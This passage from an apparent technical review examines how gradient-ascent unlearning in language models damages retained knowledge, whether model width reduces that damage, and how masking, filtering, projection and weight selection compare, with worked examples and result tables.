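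The table shows how often each model still reproduced a memorised text exactly, and its perplexity on ordinary text. The "trained mask" is an earlier method that uses examples of memorised text to choose which weights to switch off. The "data-free edit" removes the smallest components of the matrices without measuring curvature.

| Model and method | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
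|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, before | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7 billion, trained mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7 billion, data-free edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 7 billion, curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 1 billion, before | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1 billion, trained mask | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1 billion, data-free edit | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |
| 1 billion, curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |

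The curvature edit suppressed quotations that were not used to design it, so recited texts seem to depend on a shared region of the weights. Measuring curvature clearly helped in the smaller model, but in the larger one the simpler data-free edit did almost as well. The larger model forgot more of the quotations, but its perplexity also rose more, by 20% compared with 14% in the smaller model. The memorised texts differed between the two models, so this is not a controlled comparison of model size.

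In the 7-billion-parameter model, other abilities depended on the removed components to different degrees. After the removal, its scores were 95% to 106% of the original on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions supplied with the relevant text, but only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one example, the edited model worked through a word problem exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

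The edit is therefore poorly suited to removing one fact, because it suppresses recitation in general and also impairs some factual recall and arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that it fully removes memories, which they expect could return after further training. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a related limit in image generators, using curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. Curvature could show that a model was already memorising heavily, but not when this had started, and it did not reflect how many copies of a particular image the training data contained.

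The effect on individual facts depended on how common they were. Accuracy on the rarest types of fact, such as which person runs a company, fell by as much as 78%, while accuracy on the most common types, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. The ranking by frequency was approximate and came from an earlier OLMo model. Still, the pattern suggests that well-known facts depend more on directions the model also uses for much other text. An update strong enough to remove such a fact would have to change those shared directions, which would help explain the damage Borisiuk and colleagues saw when they unlearned popular facts. But Merullo and colleagues did not try to remove a popular fact, and such facts may instead have survived their edit because the model had copies in other layers.

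## Why would size change how far an unlearning step spreads?

In theory, extra width reduces the damage that an unlearning step does to unrelated knowledge, because a wider layer can keep unrelated facts further apart. It does not protect closely related facts. Experiments on model editing, further training and image classifiers mostly fit this pattern. But nobody seems to have measured how much the gradients for forgotten and retained text overlap in language models of different sizes.

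### The damage from one small step

Gradient ascent (GA) moves the weights by s·g_f, where g_f is the gradient of the forget loss and s sets the size of the step. If the step is small, any other loss changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that movement. With g_r as the gradient of the retain loss, this gives:

rise in forget loss ≈ s|g_f|²

rise in retain loss ≈ s(g_r·g_f)

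Dividing the rise in retain loss by the rise in forget loss gives the damage per unit of forgetting:

(g_r·g_f) / |g_f|² = cos φ × |g_r| / |g_f|,

where φ is the angle between the gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_f = (2, −1) and g_r = (0.2, 0.1). The inner product is 0.3 and |g_f|² is 5, so each unit of forgetting costs 0.06 units of retain loss. If g_r were (0.1, 0.2) instead, it would have the same length but be perpendicular to g_f, and the step would do no damage.

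Model size could affect the angle between the two gradients or their lengths. The gradients might be closer to perpendicular in a wider model. A model that predicts retained text better tends to have a shorter g_r. But if it also predicts the text to be forgotten better, g_f is shorter too, and the ratio of lengths may hardly change.

The inner product can even be negative. Suppose training had reached an exact minimum of the loss on all its data, with n_f forgotten examples and n_r retained ones. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so n_f·g_f + n_r·g_r = 0, and therefore

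g_r = −(n_f/n_r)·g_f.

The two gradients then point in opposite directions, and a very small ascent step lowers the average retain loss. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the average retain loss falls by about 0.01 for each unit that the forget loss rises. The step still raises the loss on any retained example whose own gradient points the same way as g_f, even though the average falls.

### When curvature decides

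That small gain soon disappears as the steps get larger. If the retain loss is at its own minimum, g_r is zero and the damage comes from curvature. Let c be the curvature of the retain loss along the direction of g_f. Moving the weights by s·g_f then raises the retain loss by about ½cs²|g_f|². Reaching an amount of forgetting F takes a step of size s = F/|g_f|², so

damage ≈ cF² / (2|g_f|²).

Doubling the forgetting therefore quadruples the damage, and precision gets worse as unlearning continues. If a linear model already fits a retained example exactly, c is proportional to the square of that example's overlap with the forgotten one, which explains the square in Dolgova and Stich's result.

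Under the formula, larger models could do better if c is smaller, which would happen if the forget gradient avoided the sharply curved directions that, according to Merullo and colleagues, many texts rely on. But larger models could do worse if they have learned the forgotten fact more firmly, because g_f would then be shorter and the weights would have to move further.

These approximations hold only for small movements. Over many steps both gradients change, and plain GA keeps taking nearly full-sized steps after the model has forgotten. The estimate of the forgetting can also be very inaccurate. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of two tokens gives the right one a probability of 0.99. If the gradient stayed constant, the gap between the two logits would have to narrow by 9.5 to reduce this probability to 0.9. It actually has to narrow by only 2.4, because the gradient grows along the way.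 AdamW's rescaling adds another error, because the movement no longer follows g_f.

Researchers can reduce these errors by recomputing the inner product at every step, as Wang and colleagues did with the G-effect. Its value began near zero and grew enormously during the run, so a single measurement at the start would have given little warning. They also found that even plain GA could do more good than harm if the amount of unlearning was limited, which is consistent with damage that grows faster than the forgetting.

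### What width does in a simple memory

In a linear memory, deleting the fact with key k₁ and value v₁ shifts the answer for another key k₂ by v₁(k₁·k₂). A wide memory that keeps its keys closer to orthogonal makes k₁·k₂ closer to zero, so deleting one fact should change its other answers less.

Suppose each key is a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions. The squares of its inner products with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry the average square with any one direction is 1/d. Two unrelated keys therefore have an inner product of about 1/√d in size. Now delete m facts whose values also have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. The squared shifts add up to about m/d, so a retained answer, itself of length 1, moves by about

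√(m/d).

With 100 deletions, the shift is 0.32 in a memory with 1,000 dimensions and 0.16 in one with 4,000. Halving the shift therefore takes four times the width, which means 16 times as many weights if the weight matrix grows in both directions.

Greater width doesn't protect related facts if their keys overlap by the same amount at every width. Suppose all the keys for facts about France share a component that gives any two of them an inner product of about 0.3, whatever the width. Deleting ten of these facts shifts the answer to an eleventh by about 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, if the deleted values are unrelated. If all ten have the same answer, such as "Paris", the shifts add in the same direction and total about 3. The answer to an unrelated fact shifts by only about 0.10 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.05 with 4,000, so quadrupling the width halves that damage.

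This is an illustration, not a model of a real network. It assumes that:

- unrelated facts have random, independent keys;
- the memory is one linear layer and returned every retained answer exactly before the deletions;
- each deletion subtracts the fact's whole value, and no later training repairs the shift;
- the developer deletes the same number of facts at every width.

A larger language model usually stores more facts, which makes these assumptions less realistic. A linear memory can't return arbitrary answers exactly for more facts than it has dimensions. Beyond that limit it already makes errors, so even a small extra shift might change an answer. The calculation also covers only width. Extra layers could reduce the damage by dividing the facts among them, or increase it by holding more copies of each fact to remove.

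Borisiuk and colleagues found a pattern similar to this prediction when they unlearned popular facts from Llama 3. The larger models lost less than the smaller ones on MMLU, but not on facts similar to the unlearned ones. However, the models had not all learned those facts equally well, so the result only weakly supports the prediction.

### Do facts overlap less in larger language models?

The most direct test would be to compute (g_r·g_f)/|g_f|² in models of several sizes, using both near and far retained text. The G-effect gives the inner product, but it takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues based their main analysis on one model and one forget set. Comparing raw G-effects between sizes would also be misleading, because the G-effect depends on gradient length.

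The closest substitute comes from research on editing. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, asked why methods such as ROME severely damage a model after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. They started from ROME's formula, in which the matrix C summarises the keys produced by ordinary text. After an edit to a fact with key k₁, the answer for another key k₂ moves by p times the change in the edited answer, where

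p = (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₂ / (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁.

If p is 0, the edit doesn't change the other answer, and if p is 1, the other answer shifts as much as the edited one.

Hu and colleagues computed p for every pair among 128 facts, in models from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. In the first layer, the values of p clustered more tightly around zero in larger models, as the width calculation predicts for unrelated facts.

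Some related pairs overlapped almost completely at every model size. In the first layer of four models, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, both native Russian speakers, was above 0.95. In GPT-J, the largest of the four at 6 billion parameters, it was 1.00. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would therefore change Bukovsky's to French too. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J, although different companies make them.

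For their main comparison of sizes, Hu and colleagues used kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis tended to rise with size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, which they interpreted as weaker overlap. But a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 however narrow it is, so a high kurtosis does not by itself mean that typical overlaps are small. Kurtosis would also rise with width if unrelated facts came to overlap less while a few related pairs still overlapped strongly, which is what the simple memory predicts.

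Factors other than size also affected kurtosis. The Llama 2 models had lower kurtosis than much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, so comparing models from different families could easily reverse the trend.

A bigger obstacle to applying this result to gradient ascent (GA) is that plain GA lacks the factor C⁻¹, which corrects for directions that ordinary text uses heavily. In the two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models that Hu and colleagues examined, most pairs of keys were close to perpendicular after the correction, but the uncorrected keys showed no such tendency. The shift from a GA step depends on the uncorrected keys. Facts in a larger model might therefore be separate enough for an edit that includes the correction, while plain GA still disturbs many of them.

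### Larger models and forgetting during further training

Ordinary training on new data can also damage old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This training has a natural end point set by the new data, which gradient ascent (GA) lacks, but here too the damage comes from changing weights that old and new tasks share.

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on five kinds of image and then on another five. They varied the learning rate and tested the models on both tasks throughout, so they could compare how much accuracy each model kept on the old task when accuracy on the new task was the same. Among models pretrained on about 14 million images, a vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the old task, and one with 86.7 million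 lost less than 0.5%.

The larger models also represented different classes more separately. Ramasesh and colleagues measured the overlap between the final hidden states for two classes, where a value near 0 means the states are almost perpendicular. In the pretrained models, the average overlap fell as model size increased.

Size made no clear difference in models without pretraining. To check this, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training the pretrained models early on the old task, so that they began with the same accuracy as models trained from scratch. The pretrained models still forgot less, and only they improved with size. For one network with 42.5 million parameters, the average overlap was 0.907 when trained from scratch and 0.466 with pretraining. Extra weights evidently don't separate knowledge unless the model has trained on varied data, so size alone doesn't give a model the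 random keys in the width calculation.

Width is not the whole explanation either. The ResNets, one of the two series, grew from 14.0 to 62.6 million parameters by adding layers at a fixed width, and they also forgot less as they got larger.

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to unlearning, because it measured damage to the broad knowledge from pretraining. They fine-tuned each model on photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) or on house numbers (SVHN), then retested it on the roughly 26,000 categories it had originally learned.

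| Model | Parameters | Accuracy before | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0 million | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Smallest vision transformer | 5.7 million | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Middle vision transformer | 19.6 million | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Largest vision transformer | 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

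After training on house numbers, the smallest vision transformer had lost 97% of its original accuracy and the largest had lost 37%. The larger models did better, but 37% is still a severe loss, and the largest ResNet lost almost all of its accuracy.

Learning house numbers did more damage than learning CIFAR-10's photographs, even though house numbers look less like the pretraining images. This is probably because the models had to change more to learn them. When Ramasesh and colleagues froze a middle-sized vision transformer and trained only a new final layer, the model reached 78% on CIFAR-10 but 31% on house numbers. So the damage depends on both how far the weights move and how much the tasks overlap, as in the curvature formula.

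Ramasesh and colleagues ran only a preliminary test on language models, with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters. They trained each model on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the best combined accuracy on the two rose with size. Larger models predict both kinds of text better anyway, so the combined accuracy does not measure how much accuracy on film reviews each model lost.

According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), longer training can eliminate the advantage that Ramasesh and colleagues found for larger models. Ramasesh and colleagues had seen no difference when they trained on the old task for about ten times longer than necessary, so the disagreement remains open. The 2025 paper identifies feature learning as a key factor in how forgetting changes with scale. A network learns features when training substantially changes its internal representations. In lazy training,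 the opposite case, the weights move so little that each example's gradient stays almost constant, and the one-step formulas stay accurate for longer.

### Why one study found that larger models forget more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model, on five tasks one after another, including simplifying text and writing headlines. They tested general knowledge with MMLU and reading comprehension with RACE, a set of school exam questions. The final column below is calculated from their scores, taking 25% as the accuracy expected from guessing.

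| Parameters | MMLU accuracy, before → after | RACE accuracy, before → after | RACE accuracy above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% → 23.8% | 36.8% → 27.3% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% → 24.5% | 42.7% → 30.1% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% → 24.3% | 48.3% → 31.4% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% → 25.6% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 66% |

Luo and colleagues measured forgetting as the fall in score divided by the original score, averaged over the five stages. Forgetting on MMLU rose steadily with model size, from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest. They suggest the larger models lost more because their original scores were higher.

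Correcting for guesses supports that explanation. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate the share of questions a model really knows as

(k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1),

where k is the number of options. By this formula, the smallest BLOOMZ model knew about 3% of the MMLU answers at the start and the largest about 11%. By the end both knew less than 1%. Each had lost nearly everything it had, so the MMLU results can't show which size was more resistant.

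On RACE, all four models stayed above chance, and the larger ones generally lost a smaller share of what they knew. Even this trend is uncertain, because Luo and colleagues used one learning rate for every size and one order of tasks. Earlier training could also matter as much as size. At 7 billion parameters, LLaMA's measured forgetting on MMLU was 34.6%, compared with 18.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that had already been trained on varied instructions.

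Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in widely used models by comparing versions from before and after a stage of training. They counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly after it, because gains on other questions can hide these losses in an average. Larger models forgot less after instruction tuning, and marginally less after further training on code or mathematics. Forgetting followed no consistent pattern after large-scale reasoning training that began from instruction-tuned models. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lost answers may still be in the weights.

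The number of parameters trained can vary separately from model size. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that forgetting grew as a power law in the number of parameters fine-tuned and in the number of update steps. Unlearning that updates every parameter changes far more of them in a large model than in a small one. Researchers comparing model sizes therefore need to report how many parameters they trained as well as how many each model has.

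### Unlearning in wide image classifiers

The best-controlled test of width studied unlearning itself, but in image classifiers. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) built the same networks at up to 21 widths. They tested five unlearning methods, including one that resembles gradient difference, and tuned each method separately for each width. This took 64,656 unlearning runs, which would be hard to do with language models that have billions of parameters.

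A network counted as overparameterised if it fitted at least 99.9% of its training images, and underparameterised if it got more than 10% of them wrong. The overparameterised networks, which were wider, usually achieved more forgetting for a reasonable loss of accuracy on new images, while the underparameterised networks gained little from unlearning.

The result depended on the goal. For privacy, Alon and Dar wanted the loss on forgotten images to match the loss on new ones. Some narrow networks did well because they had memorised little and hardly needed to change. The other goal was to remove a bias by making the network misclassify as many of the forgotten images as possible. Wide networks did better at this, unless the method used only retained images. But meeting this goal takes more forgetting than retraining would produce.

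Alon and Dar tested where unlearning changed a network's labels. They took 300 flat slices through the space of possible images, each passing through three training images, one of which the network had to forget. They then compared the network's labels before and after unlearning at 2,500 points on each slice. In the bias-removal tests, wide networks usually changed more labels close to the forgotten images and fewer elsewhere.

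This is direct evidence that width can make unlearning more local, but "close" here means similar pixel by pixel. Two photographs of the same cat can be far apart by that measure, and most points on a slice are unrealistic blends of photographs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether width protects related knowledge, such as other facts about France. Alon and Dar also compared standard networks only with narrower versions, not wider ones.

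### Too many models fit the retained data

An overparameterised model has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many settings of the weights fit equally well. A common definition of successful unlearning is finding any model with the lowest possible loss on the retained data. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that an overparameterised original model may already meet this definition without having forgotten anything.

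A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to see the problem. Its prediction is the sum of each feature times its weight:

- The retained example has features (1, 0) and the correct answer 1, so w₁ must be 1.
- The forgotten example has features (1, 1) and the correct answer 3, so w₁ + w₂ must be 3.

Training on both examples gives the weights (1, 2). Training on the retained example alone leaves w₂ free, so (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, −10) all fit it perfectly.

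Gradient ascent does not help to choose between them. With a squared-error loss, both gradients are zero at (1, 2), so ascent cannot start. If a small disturbance starts it, the forget loss rises without limit, and the weights may move towards large positive or negative values. Each step also moves w₁ away from 1, which makes the retained answer wrong. Language models use a loss that never reaches zero, so their gradients don't vanish, but they can be very small for text that the model has memorised.

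Block and colleagues therefore define the unlearned model as the least complex one that fits the retained data. If complexity means the Euclidean norm of the weights, that model is (1, 0) here. Ordinary training on the retained example would also end there if it started from (0, 0). This model predicts 1 for the forgotten example, which is off by 2. The setting (1, −10) is off by 12, so its forget loss is much higher, but it is further from the retrained model.

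To reach such a solution, Block and colleagues use the gradient of the model's output on the retained data, which stays nonzero when the loss reaches zero. For the retained example, this gradient is (1, 0), so a weight change perpendicular to it alters only w₂ and leaves the retained prediction unchanged. They then look for the simplest model that such changes can reach. In nonlinear networks, these changes keep the retained predictions fixed only to a first approximation.

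The theory gives another reason to expect size to help. In a linear model with P weights and n independent retained examples, the weights can move in P − n perpendicular directions without changing any retained prediction. With 1,000 retained examples, a model with 1,200 weights has 200 of these free directions and a model with 5,000 weights has 4,000. If the forgotten example's gradient points in a random direction, on average 17% of its squared length lies in the free directions of the smaller model and 80% in those of the larger one. A larger model has more ways to forget without damage, although plain GA doesn't restrict its updates to the free directions. It also has more ways to raise the forget loss without getting closer to the retrained model.

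This benefit depends on the amount of retained data staying fixed as the model grows. In pre-training, the amount of text usually grows with the model, so the ratio of data to weights need not fall. Fine-tuning sets such as TOFU stay the same size, so a larger model has more spare capacity relative to the data. An advantage for larger models on TOFU may therefore not carry over to facts learned in pre-training. Even on TOFU, a step in a direction that leaves the answers to the retained questions unchanged could still disturb pre-trained knowledge that those questions don't test.

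## Can the update be confined to the right weights, and does that reduce the damage?

Developers can try to make unlearning more precise by filtering each update, by changing only selected weights, or by training the model to store some knowledge separately. The evidence is strongest for filtering. Changing selected weights has sometimes worked no better than changing random ones, and separate storage cannot help a model that is already trained. Only the tests of one filter compared several sizes of the same model family, and they found no steady trend with size.

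### Masking harmful changes

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses disruption masking to limit the damage from gradient ascent (GA). This method changes a weight only if its unlearning gradient and its retaining gradient have the same sign.

The rule makes sense because training tries to lower both the unlearning loss and the retain loss, even though unlearning and retaining have opposite aims. For GA, the unlearning loss is the forget loss with its sign reversed, so the unlearning gradient is −g_f, where g_f is the gradient of the forget loss. When −g_f and the retain gradient g_r have the same sign at some weight, moving that weight in one direction lowers both losses.

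Suppose a model has four weights, with

g_f = (4, −2, 1, −3)

g_r = (1, 1, −1, −1).

A GA step of size 0.01 changes the weights by (0.04, −0.02, 0.01, −0.03). To a first approximation, the forget loss rises by 0.30 and the retain loss by 0.04. The unlearning gradient is (−4, 2, −1, 3), which has the same sign as g_r only at the second and third weights, so masking freezes the first and fourth. The remaining update raises the forget loss by only 0.05, but it lowers the retain loss by 0.03.

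In practice, the signs agree for about half the weights. A retain gradient from a single batch of text is noisy, so Sondej and colleagues take the sign from a running average over many batches.

They tested the mask by unlearning either Python code or molecular biology from models with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion parameters. They rejected runs that damaged retained performance too much, then trained the remaining models on the forgotten material again to see how much of the unlearning lasted. The mask accounted for most of the full method's 40% improvement over an earlier method called TAR.

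These results don't show how the benefit changes with size, because the three models come from different families. The comparison also didn't include plain GA, only TAR and other versions of the method.

Part of the mask's benefit may be saved computing time. A reader of *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a post on the same work, objected to a chart in which retain loss rose steeply without the mask, arguing that better settings should have prevented most of the rise. According to the reply, slower unlearning would let training on retained text repair more of the damage, but not all of it, and the run would take much longer.

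### Filtering shared directions

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports that masking single weights also fails to prevent some of the damage. In their test, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" about 84% as strongly, judging by the similarity of the two updates. The update probably weakened something the facts share, such as the model's representation of the word "capital".

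Sondej and Yang used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to decide which changes to block. They then compared the harm to the Madrid fact with the intended effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact. The harm was 33% of the intended effect when they blocked single weights and 5% when they blocked whole rows and columns of the weight matrix.

Rows and columns work better because each update is the outer product of the layer's input activations and the gradients at its output. A feature that many facts share therefore affects an entire row or column. This demonstration covered only one small group of facts, but it shows why a mask based on one retained fact may fail to protect another.

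Features can also be spread over many rows and columns. Sondej and Yang's full method therefore finds the directions along which activations and output gradients vary most, and removes them before computing the update. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) shrinks these directions instead of removing them. In one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the 50 directions with the most variation on hazardous biology text also accounted for 36% of the variation on retained text, so changing the model's response to those directions would affect both.

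The *RepSelect* experiments compared methods at the same level of damage, which makes them the best-controlled evidence for filtering. Unlearning stopped once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text diverged from the original model's by a fixed amount. The researchers then tried to restore the unwanted answers by training on related material. Across five forget sets and three models, the lasting drop in the probability of those answers was 4 to 40 times as large with *RepSelect* as with the best of five other methods, which included gradient difference and NPO. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

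But Wikipedia text and MMLU mostly test knowledge far from what was unlearned, so the result is weaker evidence about closely related facts. It also doesn't show a trend with model size. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion, and a DeepSeek model with 15.7 billion that uses only 2.4 billion for each token. Sondej and Yang's earlier tests of unlearning hazardous knowledge used only the Llama model.

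Filtering may still help larger models more. The version of *RepSelect* that its developers now recommend divides each direction by its variance on retained data, much like the correction in the editing method ROME. With ROME's correction, most facts barely overlapped in Hu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models, so filtered updates might benefit from extra width even though plain GA does not. Testing this would require running the filter on several sizes of one model family.

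### Projecting out the harmful part

Projection subtracts the part of the forget gradient that points along the retain gradient:

g_f − (g_f·g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r.

In the four-weight example, g_f·g_r and |g_r|² are both 4, so the result is g_f − g_r = (3, −3, 2, −2), which is perpendicular to g_r. The table compares the three updates at a step size of 0.01.

| Update | Change in the four weights | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
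|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GA | (0.04, −0.02, 0.01, −0.03) | +0.30 | +0.04 |
| Disruption masking | (0, −0.02, 0.01, 0) | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Projection | (0.03, −0.03, 0.02, −0.02) | +0.26 | 0 |

Projection keeps most of the forgetting, but it still moves the first and fourth weights in harmful directions and relies on the other two to compensate. They may not compensate on retained text that wasn't used to compute g_r. This could be why Sondej and colleagues found that projection helped, but less than disruption masking. A related weakness is that when gradients are averaged over retained examples, a gain on one example can mask harm to another. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) addresses this by using the gradients of individual retained examples instead of only their average.

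The protection is also only approximate. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that projection removes the first-order harm to retained text but not the damage from curvature.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, tested projection on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their version accounts for how an optimiser such as Adam rescales each weight's update, which would otherwise break the right angle that projection creates. They added it to several unlearning methods and tested each on TOFU. The table shows extraction strength on retained questions for gradient difference, the method closest to plain GA, first without projection and then with it.

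| Share of TOFU unlearned | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 → 0.16 | 0.12 → 0.26 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| 5% | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.29 → 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.12 → 0.15 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| Score before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.92 to 0.95 |

Extraction strength on the forgotten questions was almost the same with and without projection, so this compares the two at nearly equal forgetting. Projection helped in all nine cases. At 5%, the gain grew with model size, from 0.01 to 0.17. At 10%, it was about 0.03 at every size, and at 1% the middle model gained most. Even in the best case, the model kept only half of its original score on retained questions.

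Projection did more for CEU, a method that alters the model's training targets to discourage forgotten answers. When CEU alone removed 10% of TOFU, utility fell to zero at all three model sizes. Adding projection prevented this collapse about equally well at each size, and the models kept 67%, 64% and 74% of their retained extraction strength, from smallest to largest.

Projection did not always reduce the damage, and when it did, it could also weaken the unlearning. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, gradient difference left a 7-billion-parameter model with a score of zero on retained text, with or without projection. Weighted GA, which Wang and colleagues introduced, reduced another 7-billion-parameter model to chance accuracy on both hazardous cybersecurity questions and MMLU. Adding projection raised MMLU accuracy to 55.0%, close to the original 58.5%, but it also restored about two thirds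 of the model's above-chance accuracy on the hazardous questions.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* identifies a limit that applies to every filter of this kind. Its method permits updates only along directions that retained text rarely uses in the hidden states. If the hidden states for the forgotten text lie entirely in directions that retained text does use, no permitted update can change them. If a fact about France shares most of its representation with other facts about France, the permitted updates can change little of it, so protecting the other facts means forgetting less.

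### Choosing the weights in advance

Instead of filtering every step, a developer can pick the weights to change before unlearning starts. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, give each weight the score

|forget gradient| / (|retain gradient| + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They select the 20% to 80% of weights with the highest scores, add random noise to them, and run an existing unlearning method on those weights alone. The noise is meant to disturb the memorised text, because a well-trained model's gradients can be too small for unlearning to make progress.

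The score ignores sign. In the four-weight example, every retain gradient has size 1, so the scores are proportional to 4, 2, 1 and 3. The top two are the first and fourth weights, the same two that disruption masking freezes. A GA step on those two alone would raise the retain loss by 0.07, compared with 0.04 for a step on all four. Anjarlekar and Pombra also train on retained data during unlearning, which can offset some of this harm.

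They tested only models with 7 billion parameters, but they included randomly chosen weights as a control. The table shows TOFU results without added noise. Each pair gives keyword accuracy on forgotten questions, then on retained ones. Keyword accuracy measures whether key facts appear in the model's answers. Before unlearning, both accuracies were about 0.95. Refusal training teaches the model to decline the forgotten questions.

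| Share of TOFU and method | All weights | Highest-scoring weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, refusal training | 0.03 / 0.87 | 0.02 / 0.93 | 0.03 / 0.87 |
| 5%, refusal training | 0.02 / 0.87 | 0.02 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.92 |
| 10%, gradient difference | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.78 | 0.40 / 0.61 |
| 10%, NPO | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.07 / 0.30 | 0.11 / 0.33 |

Selecting weights clearly helped in the first row. In the second, random weights preserved slightly more, but that result may contain an error, because all ten scores on retained and general knowledge for random weights are identical to those for selected weights with noise.

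With gradient difference, updating only the selected weights lowered retained accuracy by 0.46 points for each point of forgetting, compared with 0.56 for updating all weights and 0.62 for updating random ones. But the model with selected weights updated still gave more than half of the facts it was supposed to forget. Damage tends to grow faster than forgetting, so part of this advantage may come from having forgotten less.

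Results on the hazardous cybersecurity questions were also mixed. With gradient difference, updating either selected or random weights cut accuracy from 45% to 26.1%, and MMLU accuracy differed by only half a point between the two. With NPO, accuracy was 28% after updating selected weights and 34% after updating random ones.

Noise may explain some of the full method's success. When Anjarlekar and Pombra added noise to every weight and ran NPO on all of them, the model scored 0.005 on forgotten TOFU questions and 0.43 on retained ones. When they confined both the noise and the updates to the selected weights, it scored 0.12 and 0.34, which is worse on both.

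*WAGLE* (2024) uses a different score, intended to find weights that are crucial for unlearning but matter little to the model's other abilities. In Anjarlekar and Pombra's tests, it preserved more of the knowledge meant to be kept in the 10% refusal task than updating every weight did, but less MMLU accuracy in both cybersecurity tests.

### Restricting layers and following the mechanism

Training fewer weights doesn't guarantee that other knowledge is spared. When Anjarlekar and Pombra used LoRA adapters for refusal training on TOFU, keyword accuracy on retained questions fell from 0.96 to 0.20. With gradient difference or NPO, training adapters or only the last layers barely changed the model. Anjarlekar and Pombra searched the same range of learning rates for every method, and adapters often need higher rates than full training, so the test may have been unfair to adapters.

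The type of layer changed may matter more than the number of weights changed. When Sondej and colleagues tested disruption masking, they got the most consistent results by changing the first weight matrix in each MLP, or the equivalent gating matrix. Changing the second matrix, or the parts of attention that determine how much each token draws on the others, did much more damage to general performance. They suggest that changes to the first matrix can switch off neurons that later training has difficulty switching back on. If so, the second matrix might still hold the information, and the method would be suppressing it durably.

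Mechanistic unlearning, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to target the parts of the model that look up the fact. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), it finds these components with simple classifiers or causal tests, then trains only those. This leaves less opportunity for training to hide the answer by changing a later layer.

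The method depends on finding the right components, and it is hard to check whether they have been found. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that researchers often judge one way of locating knowledge by whether it agrees with another, even though both could be wrong. It addresses this by choosing where a model will store certain data before training the model on them, so that the true location is known. It also cites evidence that targeting the weights identified by localisation methods has no causal relation to success in unlearning. This extends the doubts that Hase and colleagues raised about editing. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore treats evidence about location as only one input to the choice of weights, and examines whether that choice should change during unlearning.

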